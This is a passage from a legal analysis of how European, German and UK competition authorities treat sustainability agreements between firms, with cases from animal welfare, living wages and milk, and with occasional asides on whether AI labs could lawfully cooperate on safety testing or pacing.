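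The exemption could apply only to a small local market, such as three firms near Graz that install diagnostic software in doctors' surgeries and agree to test it before installing it. None of the AI companies that called for a slowdown in 2026 operates on that scale.

The Greek letter would be more useful in theory, since its public-interest ground is broad enough to include AI safety. The sandbox would not be available, because it is reserved for sustainable development. The letter lasts only while the facts stay the same, so it would need frequent renewal in an industry where the leading companies release new models every few weeks or months. The labs would still have to consider 26 other national authorities, the Commission and the courts.

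A promise not to enforce, like the Dutch one, might work better for a common testing standard. The AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, so an authority could decide not to pursue labs that agree on common methods for meeting that duty, much as the ACM tolerates agreements that help firms obey environmental law. The labs would be carrying out the legislator's decision, without agreeing on when to release their models or how fast to develop them. But the Commission would have to make the same promise, because under Regulation 1/2003 national authorities lose the power to apply Article 101 to a case once the Commission opens its own proceedings.

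## German tolerance of animal welfare and living wage schemes

The Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, looks at each plan that firms bring to it and may decide not to open proceedings. Germany has no counterpart to the Austrian exemption or the Greek sandbox, and it is not among the seven European countries that Galli and Santoni compare, all of which deal with sustainability explicitly in their national competition rules. The Bundeskartellamt has used its discretion for animal welfare, which the Austrian exemption mostly leaves out. The Commission later included animal welfare and living incomes in its 2023 definition of sustainability.

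In the winter of 2021–22 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, reviewed three plans from the food sector. It had no objection to a project on wages for banana workers, tolerated a uniform payment to farmers who keep their animals in better conditions, and rejected a surcharge on milk.

### Initiative Tierwohl

German farmers, meat producers and food retailers founded Initiative Tierwohl, an animal welfare scheme, in 2015. Farms that join must meet standards above the legal minimum, and the rest of the supply chain pays them for the extra cost. Most of the money comes from the four largest food retailers: Edeka, Rewe, Aldi and the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl and Kaufland.

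Until the end of 2020 the retailers paid into a fund that compensated the farmers. According to Initiative Tierwohl, they contributed €645 million, or a little over €100 million a year. Since January 2021 farmers have received a premium from their slaughterhouses instead. The Bundeskartellamt's *Achieving sustainability in a competitive environment*, a press release of 18 January 2022, puts the premium at €5.28 per pig and 2.75 to 4 cents per kilo of poultry, depending on the type of bird. A slaughtered pig weighs roughly 95 kilos, so the pig premium was 5 to 6 cents a kilo.

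These sums are small, but every participating slaughterhouse paid the same amounts. Slaughterhouses normally compete to buy pigs, and the uniform premium fixed part of the price. Suppose meeting the standard costs one farm €3 a pig and another €8, and both are offered €5.28. The first farm might have accepted less from a slaughterhouse free to bargain, and the second will probably stay out of the scheme.

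The authority had advised the initiative since 2014 and knew about this problem. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said it had tolerated the standard premium for a transitional period because the project was pioneering. He did not explain further, but farmers have to give pigs more space before they earn anything from it, and a guaranteed sum presumably makes that investment easier.

In return, the authority asked for changes, starting with labelling. Shoppers who cannot tell which meat comes from participating farms cannot reward the shops that sell more of it. In September 2017 the Bundeskartellamt (2017) did not object to the initiative's plans for poultry, but called for a system that would let customers identify the pig meat. The initiative then introduced a clear label in several stages.

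The Bundeskartellamt also wanted competition over the payment to farmers. When the initiative planned to extend its model to beef cattle in 2022, the authority suggested replacing the standard premium with a recommendation to compensate farmers for their costs, as the initiative already did for calves.

On 25 May 2023 the Bundeskartellamt announced that Initiative Tierwohl would replace its compulsory premium with a non-binding recommendation from 2024. The authority doubted that the premium was still indispensable, because the initiative had established itself, many firms had joined, and competing labels did without compulsory prices (*More competition elements to be included in animal welfare initiative “Initiative Tierwohl”*, 2023). The trade article *Initiative Tierwohl is positioning itself for the future* reports that the scheme accounts for 90% of poultry sales and over 50% of pork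 sales at participating retailers. The competing labels are probably the best evidence that the premium was no longer indispensable, since they show that farmers will improve conditions without a fixed payment, as the Better Life label also showed for chicken in the Netherlands.

The authority never ruled the premium unlawful. It raised concerns and the initiative gave way, much as firms rewrote their contracts to please the Commission before 2004. This was quick and cheap, but it produced no judgment that other firms could rely on. The transitional period was also long, and the initiative had paid farmers in some form for nine years by the time the uniform premium ended. The Bundeskartellamt still tolerates a separate "piglet fund", which retailers and slaughterhouses pay into so that more pig breeders join and the initiative can trace an animal from the sow farm onwards.

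### Living wages for banana workers

In January 2020 seven retailers signed a voluntary agreement to promote living wages and incomes in their agricultural supply chains. Banana Link's *German retailers step closer to Living Wages and Incomes* (2021) lists them as Lidl, Aldi Süd, Aldi Nord, Kaufland, Rewe, dm and Tegut. A living wage is enough for a worker's family to live decently and can be well above the legal minimum. The retailers started with bananas, working with GIZ, the German government's development agency.

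The Bundeskartellamt decided the case on 25 November 2021, according to its *German Retailers Working Group* (2022). The retailers planned to agree common voluntary standards for the supply chain of their own-brand bananas, buy more responsibly, develop ways of monitoring wages, and gradually sell more bananas whose growers pay a living wage. The Bundeskartellamt had no competition concerns. The retailers would not exchange information on purchase prices, other costs, production volumes or margins, and no one in the supply chain would have to charge a minimum price or a surcharge. The retailers also made no agreement on whether or how to pass on higher costs, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

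If living wages add 50 cents to the cost of a box of bananas, one chain can absorb the increase, another can raise its shelf price, and a third can look for a more efficient importer, without any of them knowing what the others pay.

The authority saw no restriction that worried it, so it did not have to apply the exemption. Arguing for the exemption would have been difficult for the retailers, because the workers who gain live in countries such as Ecuador and the shoppers who might pay more live in Germany. Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines, the higher wages would have counted only to the extent that German shoppers valued them.

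One term of the project came closer to a restriction of competition. By 2025, each member had to source at least half of its bananas for the German market as "living wage bananas", according to a press release in Fruchtportal's *A recent report underlines Ecuador's leadership in paying living wages*. A common quota limits how far a chain can compete with cheaper fruit. But members could still buy the rest of their bananas as they chose, and they had agreed to the quota voluntarily.

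Retailers could also act independently. That press release, on the group's first analysis of wages in Ecuador in January 2023, did not list Lidl or Tegut as members. In April 2024, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lidl Germany and Sainsbury's 'sidestep' joint retailer approach on living wages* reported that Lidl had kept its distance from a wider project by retailers in four European countries. The freedom to leave makes a scheme safer under competition law but less reliable for workers. The German group has lasted, though, and celebrated five years of work on bananas at a trade fair in 2026, according to Fructidor's *Living Wage and sustainability debated in Berlin*.

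The Bundeskartellamt let a cocoa scheme go ahead in a similar way in June 2023. The German Initiative on Sustainable Cocoa brings together chocolate makers, retailers, public authorities and campaign groups to help farmers in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire earn a living income. It encourages members to commit to minimum prices, quotas and premiums, which each member sets for itself. The Bundeskartellamt's *German Initiative on Sustainable Cocoa* (2023) notes that members are not punished for falling short and that the published figures do not name producers or regions. Farmers also receive only a small part of the price of a chocolate bar, so higher farm prices would do little to align bar prices. The authority decided against a detailed examination "for now".

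This design resembles the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, under which each company sets its own risk thresholds. It is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to defend, but it does the least to bind a reluctant member.

### The milk surcharge

The Bundeskartellamt was much stricter with Agrardialog Milch, a project of German milk producers who said that the price of raw milk did not cover their costs. It decided the matter in two steps, on 6 October 2021 and 10 January 2022, according to its *Financing concept for a market-compliant and fair distribution of risks and burdens* (2022).

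The surcharge would have worked like this:

1. Someone calculates the average cost of producing milk across the whole farming sector.
2. That average becomes the basis for a standard surcharge on top of the base price that dairies pay farmers.
3. A binding clause in the contracts between farmers, dairies and retailers adjusts the surcharge as costs change.
4. Each buyer passes the surcharge along the chain until it reaches the milk shelf.

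If the average cost of milk were 45 cents a kilo and the base price 40 cents, a surcharge that closed the gap would be 5 cents. If feed prices rose and pushed the average cost to 48 cents, the surcharge would rise to 8. In effect, the industry would have guaranteed farmers a price no lower than average cost, whatever the demand for milk.

The producers argued that the surcharge could help finance the transformation of German farming. But they had set no criteria for how farmers should produce the milk, so a farmer could collect the surcharge without changing anything. In the Bundeskartellamt's *Surcharges without improved sustainability in the milk sector*, published on 25 January 2022, Mundt said that the wish for a higher income could not by itself justify an exemption. The authority also expected the scheme to raise milk prices across the industry, so shoppers could not have avoided the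 increase by switching shops.

Mundt added that farmers who agree on price components among themselves clearly break competition law. Yet his authority was already tolerating an agreed price component in Initiative Tierwohl, and two months later, on 29 March 2022, it announced that it would tolerate another in the milk programme QM+. Under QM+, retailers pay dairies a binding animal welfare surcharge, which the dairies pass on to farmers. The Bundeskartellamt's *Increasing animal welfare in milk production* (2022) gives the surcharge as 1.2 cents per kilo of raw milk in the first phase, which ran until 2024.

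QM+ differed from the refused scheme in several ways. Farmers had to meet animal welfare criteria to get the money, and qualifying products carried a label. Only some dairies would take part, and many other milk labels competed with it. The firms could also bargain a little, because each dairy and retailer agreed between themselves how much raw milk a product represents. The surcharge on a kilo of cheese is 9.6 cents if they count it as 8 kilos of milk and 12 cents if they count it as 10.

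### What separated the accepted schemes from the refused one

| Scheme | Common price element | What producers must do for it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana living wages | None | Pay a living wage | No concerns, November 2021 |
| Initiative Tierwohl | €5.28 per pig, 2.75–4 cents per kilo of poultry | Keep animals above the legal standard | Tolerated until the end of 2023 |
| QM+ milk | 1.2 cents per kilo of raw milk | Meet animal welfare criteria | Tolerated until 2024 |
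| Cocoa living income | None, each member sets its own | No common requirement | No detailed examination, June 2023 |
| Agrardialog milk surcharge | Surcharge based on average costs | Nothing | Refused, January 2022 |

The authority is unlikely to object to agreements that leave prices alone, even if their aim is purely social. Firms that agree on part of a price must tie it to a specific improvement beyond what the law requires, leave shoppers an alternative, and expect to drop the price element once the scheme can work without it. The authority does not accept an agreement that only raises prices, even if the money might later fund a good cause. Mundt said in January 2022 that cooperation "must not only aim to increase the margins of a few companies".

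The test is sensible because, as Galli and Santoni point out, an enforcer may find it hard to distinguish the premium that consumers willingly pay for a sustainable product from the result of price coordination. Requiring a measurable improvement is one way to tell them apart. A joint slowdown by AI labs would raise the same question. If the labs agreed to wait 90 days but did not agree on any safety work to do in that time, the delay would closely resemble a surcharge with no conditions attached.

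The weakness of the German approach is that the authority published no estimate of what the improvements were worth, whereas the ACM had done so for the Chicken of Tomorrow. *The German FCO at the Intersection between Competition Law and Sustainability Initiatives*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, interprets the German cases as requiring collective benefits that outweigh the harm to competition, but adds that firms in Germany currently struggle to assess their plans reliably. Without such an estimate, a firm cannot know whether 10 cents a kilo would have been too much.

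### What tolerance does not give

German tolerance, like the Greek letters and the Dutch policy rule, covers only the authority's own conduct and does not exempt a scheme from Article 101. The Bundeskartellamt described its treatment of QM+ as a matter of discretion and said it would reassess the surcharge after the first phase.

If a slaughterhouse had stopped paying the €5.28 in 2022 and a farmer had sued, the slaughterhouse could have argued that the agreement breached Article 101 and was void, and the judge would have had to decide that question afresh. A sausage maker that had bought the meat of 10,000 pigs could have claimed up to €52,800 in damages if it proved that the agreement was unlawful and that it had borne the whole premium. In Germany, a final finding of infringement binds the courts in such cases, but a decision to leave a scheme alone does not bind them.

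The German retailers' banana project covers the German market, but a wider scheme among retailers in four countries would need four authorities to tolerate it. In the Tierwohl case the Bundeskartellamt said it did not want to pre-empt the Commission, which could soon give an opinion on farm sustainability agreements.

Under German law, competitors that plan to cooperate can also demand a formal decision from the authority if they have a considerable legal and economic interest in one. In it, the authority states that, on the facts it knows, it has no reason to act, but this is not an exemption. The federal government (Bundesregierung) expected about five cases a year when it introduced the right. About five years later, it admits in its *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026) that there have been far fewer. Perhaps an informal talk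 is enough for most firms, or perhaps those with doubtful agreements prefer not to force an answer.

### Cases and legislation in 2025 and 2026

No new sustainability case of similar importance seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026. The authority still clears other kinds of cooperation, such as an information exchange for leftover semiconductor stock in the car industry, which it approved in the second half of 2025, according to the law firm SZA's newsletter *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht Januar 2026* (2026).

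The government's bill of 14 August 2026 would amend the German competition act, but its summary lists no general exemption for sustainability. The bill would extend the EU's special rule for farm sustainability agreements to purely German agreements that do not affect trade between Member States. It would also let firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and its supplier, demand a formal decision. *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Jeglinski, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about the reform at a parliamentary hearing in October.

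The same bill is much more generous to broadcasters. It would exempt private broadcasters from the German ban when they cooperate on business matters, but not editorial ones, because the government wants them to be able to compete with the large online platforms and so preserve a diversity of opinion. Public broadcasters would get a separate exception. Germany is evidently willing to put a public interest ahead of competition, but it does so by naming an industry and an aim in a statute. It can lift only its own ban, not the EU ban in Article 101, and under the bill private broadcasters can demand a formal decision only if the authority sees no breach of that article.

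## The Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements

German firms could only guess whether the Bundeskartellamt would accept their next plan, because it decided case by case. In June 2023, the European Commission tried to make the law more predictable by adding a chapter on sustainability agreements to its Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. The chapter took effect on 1 July. Little, Berg and colleagues (2023) recount in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* that the 2001 guidelines had a chapter on environmental standards, but the 2010 guidelines did not mention sustainability agreements.

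The Commission starts from the problem that people who make or buy a product often ignore the harm it does to others, such as pollution. It holds that governments should correct this mainly through public policy and regulation, and that agreements between firms can help where these measures fall short.

### What counts as a sustainability agreement

A sustainability agreement is any cooperation between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective, whatever its form. The Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources while leaving future generations able to meet their own needs. The concept covers economic, environmental and social development. The Commission's examples include cutting greenhouse gases, upholding human rights, ensuring a living income, fostering resilient infrastructure and innovation, reducing food waste and protecting animals.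 The list is not exhaustive, and it is much wider than Austria's, which covers only ecological aims.

A sustainability agreement is still subject to the rules for the type of cooperation it involves. Rivals that jointly develop a less energy-intensive process, for example, have a research agreement, and can use the regulation that exempts many such agreements in advance if they meet its conditions. Rivals that jointly buy only low-impact materials must consult the guidance on joint purchasing as well as the sustainability chapter. If the two conflict, the firms may rely on whichever is more favourable. However, the Commission assesses agreements that set sustainability standards under the sustainability chapter alone.

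### Whether AI safety could be a sustainability objective

The chapter does not mention AI, so a lab would have to fit safety into the general wording.

The guidelines offer a fair amount of support for treating AI safety agreements as sustainability agreements. They list human rights and resilient infrastructure among sustainability objectives, and they refer to a United Nations target for reliable, resilient infrastructure that supports human well-being. Labs that jointly test whether their models could help someone attack a power grid or water system are protecting that kind of infrastructure. The definition of sustainable development also covers future generations, who would benefit if the labs prevented a pandemic. The guidelines' economic reasoning about harm to others applies too. A subscriber who enjoys a more capable model bears little of the harm when someone else uses it for a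 cyberattack, just as a driver breathes little of their own car's exhaust.

The term "sustainability" can also be read more narrowly. The Commission describes it in terms of how society consumes and uses resources, and its examples are about how firms make and package goods, what they put in them, and how they treat workers and animals. The seventeen UN goals it cites date from 2015, and none of them is about AI. Innovation is one of the listed objectives, so labs that agreed to slow it down would be working against one of the aims they invoked. If every serious public interest counted as sustainability, the term would exclude very little. Commission officials do not seem eager to broaden it. Law360 reported in September 2026 that the EU's top antitrust enforcer saw competition in AI as reducing risk.

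The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail for AI safety in general. An agreement with a specific aim already on the list, such as keeping hospitals and power grids running, would have a better chance.

The answer makes only a limited difference, because labs outside the chapter could still use Article 101(3) and the Commission's ordinary guidance on research, standards and information exchange. They would lose the soft safe harbour and have to argue by analogy that benefits to society count. The analogy is reasonable, because the Commission presents its rule on such benefits as an interpretation of Article 101(3) itself.

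### Agreements that do not need an exemption

Agreements that do not affect price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation cannot breach the ban. The European Commission gives four examples of what competitors may do:

- agree to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty that a state has not fully implemented or enforced, such as a ban on child labour or on logging certain tropical trees
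- agree on their internal conduct, for instance to stop using single-use plastics in their offices
- set up a database of suppliers with good or bad records, as long as nobody has to buy from or avoid any of them, and no firm reveals whom it buys from
- run a campaign to make customers aware of the harm their consumption does, without jointly advertising particular products.

The treaty example is the most useful, because it covers agreements not to make or import a product. It applies only where there is a treaty, whereas the Dutch authority also tolerates agreements that help to enforce national law. If governments ever set precise limits on frontier AI in a treaty, labs could perhaps use the same reasoning in a country that failed to apply them.

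### How a genuine aim can change the analysis

When an agreement affects competition, the firms' aim can determine how an authority must examine it. If the firms substantiate that their main object is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by its nature, the European Commission will examine its effects. It will look at the firms' market power, how much of the market the agreement covers, what sensitive information the firms exchange, and whether the agreement appreciably raises prices or reduces output, variety, quality or innovation. It must be clear that the firms are pursuing the aim. A system for checking that participants keep their promises counts in the firms' favour.

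None of this helps firms that use the environment as cover for fixing prices, sharing out customers, or limiting output or innovation. The Commission also names three restrictions by object that are easier to commit by accident:

- agreeing how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers
- putting direct pressure on outsiders to stop selling products that do not meet the standard
- agreeing to develop a technology no further than the law requires, an example it took from its 2021 decision against carmakers.

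It is uncertain how much of the Commission's more lenient treatment the courts would accept. The Commission relies by analogy on *Generics (UK)* (2020), a case about payments that kept cheaper copies of a medicine off the market. The Court of Justice accepted in that case that benefits to competition can raise doubts about whether an agreement's object is to restrict competition. An environmental benefit such as cleaner air is not a benefit to competition, and in the Portuguese football case of 2026 the Court distinguished aims that favour competition from aims that are legitimate but neutral. Firms can still rely on the passage as a guide to the Commission's own enforcement.

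### The soft safe harbour

Most sustainability agreements set a standard. Competitors promise, for example, to phase out a polluting material, to buy only from producers who meet certain conditions, or to give animals more space. Many of these standards specify a result and let each firm find its own way to it. The European Commission considers a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets all six of these conditions:

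1. The firms develop the standard transparently, and every interested competitor can take part.
2. The standard imposes no obligation, direct or indirect, on firms that do not want to join.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to do better.
4. Participants exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard objectively needs.
5. All firms have effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including any label, and can adopt it later.
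6. Either the standard does not significantly raise the price or reduce the quality of the products, or the participants together have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

Two of the Commission's examples illustrate the choice in the last condition. In one, breakfast cereal makers with 100% of the market agree to limit excess packaging to 3%, down from about 15%. Packaging made up 6% of the wholesale price and its cost fell by around 10%, so cereal became about half a per cent cheaper. The agreement qualifies despite covering the whole market, because prices did not rise. In the other, fruit traders adopt a label that guarantees fair living wages and excludes child labour. The labelled fruit costs more, but the traders' market shares are small enough to qualify, ranging from 12% for pineapples to 20% for mangoes. With 25% of the mango market, they would have had to show that the price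 rise was not significant.

The 20% limit applies to everything the participants sell in the market, including products without the label. According to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*, an earlier version of the chapter did not include the market-share alternative. The Commission added it so that smaller groups of firms would not have to prove that prices and quality were unaffected.

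The safe harbour is soft in two respects. A standard that fails one of the six conditions is assessed individually rather than presumed unlawful. An authority can still act against a standard that meets all six, for example if several standards in the same market together push prices up.

Another example is a standard that covers 85% of the clothing sold in the EU. Participating brands and shops sell only clothes whose makers pay a minimum wage, and textile workers' pay rises by 20% on average. Wages are around 30% of the local cost of producing a cotton shirt, so the shirt's factory price rises by at most 6%. Brands and retailers add a margin of 200 to 300% for transport and other costs, so the prices they charge rise by at most 1.5 to 2%. Measured prices hardly changed, so the Commission concludes that Article 101(1) does not apply to the agreement.

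An agreement that limits the participants' output of the products concerned does not count as a sustainability standard, so it cannot use the safe harbour even if it meets every condition. The distinction is narrow, because the Commission accepts agreements to phase out polluting products. Washing machine makers that replace inefficient models with better ones can sell as many machines as before. But the Dutch power companies planned to withdraw a tenth of the country's generating capacity, so they would have needed an individual assessment.

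### Three kinds of benefit

Firms that need an exemption must make concrete and verifiable claims about the benefits, as under the 2004 guidelines. The European Commission examines whether an agreement is indispensable before it examines whether consumers get a fair share of the benefits, because the effects of an unnecessary restriction should not be weighed. It expects competition to supply most of the sustainable products that customers want. An agreement may still be necessary if buyers misjudge future savings, if rivals could copy a greener product without paying to introduce it, or if a label needs many participants to cover its costs. Firms cannot argue that they need an agreement to comply with a law that each of them must obey anyway. They can agree to go substantially beyond the law, or to reach its goal faster or more cheaply if the law leaves room for that. The Dutch economics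 minister was stricter in 2014. After the ACM had found against the coal agreement, the minister concluded that the power companies could not show it was indispensable, because other policies could achieve the same gain.

For the fair share, the Commission distinguishes three kinds of benefit:

| Benefit | What the buyer gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual use value | A better or cheaper product | Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser that taste better |
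| Individual non-use value | The satisfaction of doing less harm to others | Furniture made from sustainably grown wood, for which buyers willingly pay more |
| Collective benefit | A share in a gain that reaches society at large, whatever the buyer thinks of it | Cleaner air for drivers when everybody uses less polluting fuel |

Willingness to pay can serve as evidence of non-use value, as in the Dutch chicken case. The Commission warns that what people say in surveys may differ from what they do in shops, and asks that questions account for social norms and what people expect others to do. Mulder and colleagues had found that shoppers would pay more for chicken if many others bought the same kind, so this advice addresses a weakness in such studies.

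Collective benefits count only if the consumers in the market where the agreement restricts competition substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or form part of that group. The agreement must leave those consumers, as a group, no worse off. If it makes fuel more expensive and the air cleaner, drivers benefit along with other citizens, but only their own share of the benefit counts as compensation. Sustainable cotton improves soil and water only where it is grown, so for clothing buyers that benefit counts only to the extent that they would pay more for clothes made from it.

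The paint makers' agreement costs the buyers of a million tins €1 million a year and produces cleaner water worth €1.5 million to villagers downstream. If 2% of that gain reaches people who buy the paint, the Commission would count only €30,000 against the €1 million cost, and the agreement would fail.

Suppose instead that the solvent polluted the air across the whole country, the benefit was still €1.5 million, and paint buyers made up 60% of the population. Then €900,000 would count, leaving a shortfall of €100,000. If buyers were also willing to pay an extra 15 cents a tin for other people's sake, that would add €150,000 and the agreement would pass. Firms may combine all three kinds of benefit in this way.

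To rely on collective benefits, firms must describe them with evidence, define who receives them, show that these people overlap with the product's buyers, and show that the buyers' share, together with any individual benefits, outweighs the harm to those buyers. Reports by public authorities or recognised academic bodies carry particular weight. Evidence without figures may be enough if it shows a clear and more than marginal gain. The Commission acknowledges that it has little experience of measuring collective benefits and promises more guidance once it has gained more.

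The rule will be especially hard for climate agreements to satisfy. Firms must still discount later benefits, and the Commission thinks a substantial overlap is less likely when a benefit is dispersed among a large section of society. The benefits of cutting carbon dioxide are dispersed among people in every country.

A collective benefit often appears only if most of an industry joins an agreement. If only two out of ten washing machine makers drop their polluting models, shoppers can still buy such models from the other eight. An agreement can cover a whole industry and still meet the last condition, that some competition must remain, if the firms compete vigorously on at least one important point, such as price. They may even eliminate competition for a limited time, provided this does not affect how competition develops afterwards.

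### The washing machines again

The European Commission applies these rules to a hypothetical agreement that closely resembles the one it approved in 2000. Manufacturers with almost 100% of the market agree to phase out models in energy classes F to H, which account for about 35% of sales, within two years. A buyer who would have chosen one of these models pays at least €40 to €70 more for a machine, but the average buyer recovers this through lower electricity and water bills within one to two years, and the overwhelming majority do so within four. The machines last at least five years.

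Most buyers do not lose money, even if they take four years to recover the higher price. A household that pays €70 more and recovers it in two years saves €35 a year, or €175 over five years, for a net gain of €105. A household that washes rarely and needs four years saves €17.50 a year, or €87.50 over five years, for a net gain of €17.50. Discounting future savings at 5% a year reduces that second gain to about €6.

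There are also collective benefits, because power stations pollute less. People who buy washing machines make up the overwhelming majority of the population, so it is easy to establish that the buyers and the beneficiaries overlap. The Commission counts the cut in pollution only as far as other rules, such as emissions trading, do not already deal with it. This excludes most of the value of the carbon savings, which had been the largest item in 2000.

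The example also explains why an agreement was needed to get shoppers to buy a machine that would save them money, which the old decision did not. Here the industry has tried advertising campaigns, and studies show that these failed because many people find it hard to weigh future savings against a higher price today. A less restrictive agreement would not have worked, so the phase-out is indispensable.

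The Commission has also changed its classification. In 2000 it called the phase-out a restriction by object, while in the example it refers only to likely negative effects. The agreement still breaches Article 101(1) and probably qualifies for exemption, but the buyers' own savings are enough to justify the exemption. The Commission accepts that collective benefits alone may sometimes suffice but gives no worked example of this, so firms whose customers would never recover the extra cost have little to model an agreement on.

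### When a government takes part

The European Commission explains that an agreement remains subject to Article 101 even if public authorities know about it, encourage it, make it easier or help to bring it about, as long as the firms keep their autonomy. The Dutch power companies' plan had already been subject to competition law, even though it was part of a national agreement that the government had signed.

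Firms escape liability if public authorities compel or require them to conclude the agreement. The Commission says they also escape liability if authorities "reinforce the effect" of an agreement. Firms should be careful about relying on that phrase, because the judgments the Commission cites concern national rules on fees and deal largely with whether a state may adopt such rules.

In a September 2026 speech reported by Euronews, Ursula von der Leyen called for the pacing of frontier AI models. Because this was only encouragement, Article 101 would still apply to labs that responded by agreeing on a common pace, although her words might persuade the Commission to impose a smaller fine. A regulation that obliged every lab to wait 90 days would be different, because no lab would have a choice.

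### The British exception for climate agreements

The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 contains a ban much like the one in Article 101, but since leaving the EU the country can interpret its ban independently. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its *Green agreements guidance* on 12 October 2023. The guidance covers only environmental agreements, so living wage schemes fall outside it. It lists agreements that are unlikely to cause concern, including non-binding targets for a whole industry and projects that none of the participants could carry out alone.

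The CMA normally applies the same fair share test as the Commission, but for climate change it allows firms to count "the totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers" (quoted in Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*, 2023).

Suppose an agreement costs its customers £50 million a year and prevents £80 million of climate damage to UK consumers, of which those customers would have suffered £8 million. Under the normal test, only the £8 million counts, so the agreement fails. Under the climate exception, all £80 million counts, so the agreement passes if it meets the other conditions.

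Oxera's *Green agreements* reports that the CMA justifies the exception by the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change". An advocate of AI safety agreements could make the same argument about a catastrophe caused by AI, but the CMA would have to create a separate exception for it. The existing exception does not count benefits to people outside the UK, which has less than 1% of the world's population.

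The CMA's guidance also gives firms some practical protection. They can ask the CMA for informal advice before they sign an agreement. *CMA offers guidance to help firms meet green goals without breaking law* (Speare-Cole, 2023) reported that the CMA does not expect to take action against agreements that follow the guidance. Firms that also sell in the EU still have to satisfy Article 101, so the exception is most useful for purely British schemes.

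### Criticism of the chapter

Most of the published criticism is that the Commission did too little. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) notes that benefits outside the market still play a very minor part, which disappointed those who had hoped for an approach like Austria's. Conventus Law calls the 20% limit practical but notes that an environmental standard achieves more when more firms adopt it, and that broad participation will usually exceed the limit. The Commission's remark about two washing machine makers out of ten supports this. The problem is smaller than it looks, however, because the limit matters only when prices rise or quality falls significantly. The cereal makers, for example, qualified even though they covered the whole market.

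The law firm Cleary Gottlieb made a more radical case in its comments on the British draft, which would apply equally to the Commission's chapter. It started from the principle that the polluter pays. If a product does £10 of environmental damage that its price does not reflect, an agreement that prevents the damage and adds £6 to the price makes society better off. On this view, buyers are not owed compensation for the increase, because the old price was too low. The firm wanted authorities to count benefits worldwide and to drop the requirement of full compensation. Simon Holmes and the environmental law group ClientEarth were happier with the British approach, and welcomed the draft as a "tremendous development" in Holmes's *CMA Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter 1 Prohibition*.

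Sceptics worry about letting private firms make these decisions at all. Henk Don of the Dutch authority argued in 2013 that weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains is a political decision, and Gjendemsjø wants only economic efficiencies to count. Their objections apply more strongly to the British exception than to the Commission's chapter, because the Commission still insists that buyers as a group must not end up worse off. Galli and Santoni conclude that competition law can support sustainability regulation but cannot replace it, which is close to the Commission's view.

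Colangelo (2024) finds that the Commission cautiously confirmed its traditional position while considering broader kinds of benefit and keeping some flexibility. That seems right, because the overlap rule extends the exception for related markets in the 2004 guidelines, but the Commission has left open how to measure the benefits that now count under it. Galli and Santoni want clearer standards of proof, which firms need more than a longer list of permitted aims. The Commission promised to answer novel questions in informal guidance letters, but according to Mondaq's *First informal guidance letters on sustainability-related agreements*, it issued the first two only on 9 July 2025, two years after the chapter took effect.

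## The statutory exclusion for farming and the Commission's first opinions and letters

Firms that follow the Commission's 2023 sustainability chapter still have to satisfy Article 101. Farmers have an easier option for some sustainability agreements. In December 2021 the European Parliament and the Council added Article 210a to the EU's regulation on farm markets. Under this article, the ban in Article 101(1) does not apply to certain agreements that set sustainability standards above the legal minimum. The parties need no exemption, so they do not have to show that buyers end up no worse off.

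The legislators could do this because the Treaty treats farming differently from other industries. The law firm White & Case explains that, under Article 42 TFEU, competition law applies to farm products only through regulations adopted under the common agricultural policy. The Treaty has no similar article for AI. Farmers whose agreement does not fit Article 210a can still rely on Article 101(3) and the Commission's general guidelines.

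### What the farm exclusion requires

The Commission adopted guidelines on the exclusion on 7 December 2023, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New EU antitrust guidelines for food agri sustainability agreements* (2023). Clark Hill's *French wine sustainability agreement approved* lists four requirements:

1. The agreement must involve farmers or other agricultural producers. They can agree among themselves or with firms further along the food chain, but supermarkets cannot use the exclusion without a producer.
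2. It must concern agricultural products.
3. It must aim at a sustainability standard higher than the law requires.
4. Every restriction of competition must be indispensable to achieving that standard.

The standard must also serve one of the article's aims. The original aims were protecting the environment, reducing pesticide use and the danger of antimicrobial resistance, and improving animal health and welfare.

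| Condition | Article 101(3) | Article 210a |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Firms must prove a gain in production, distribution or progress | The agreement must aim at a standard above the legal minimum |
| Fair share for consumers | Firms must prove it | No such condition |
| Indispensability | Firms must prove it | The same condition applies |
| Remaining competition | Firms must prove it | No condition in advance, but an authority can step in later |

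Poultry farmers were parties to the Chicken of Tomorrow agreement, which improved animal welfare beyond what the law required, so today it might qualify for the exclusion. The ACM's finding that buyers would lose 64 cents a kilo would no longer decide the case, because Article 210a does not require that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The parties would still have to show that they could not improve conditions without the agreement, which the ACM doubted. The German milk surcharge would fail even under Article 210a, because its organisers set no standard for how farmers should produce the milk.

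*New EU antitrust regime for agricultural cooperation* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) calls this approach "radically different, and arguably better" than the one in the Commission's general guidelines. The consumer association BEUC (2023) welcomed genuine sustainability gains but warned that farm agreements could impose unjustified price rises on consumers, serve as greenwashing, or hinder more ambitious improvements. The fair share condition usually guards against unjustified price rises, but Article 210a does not include it.

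### Safeguards after the agreement has started

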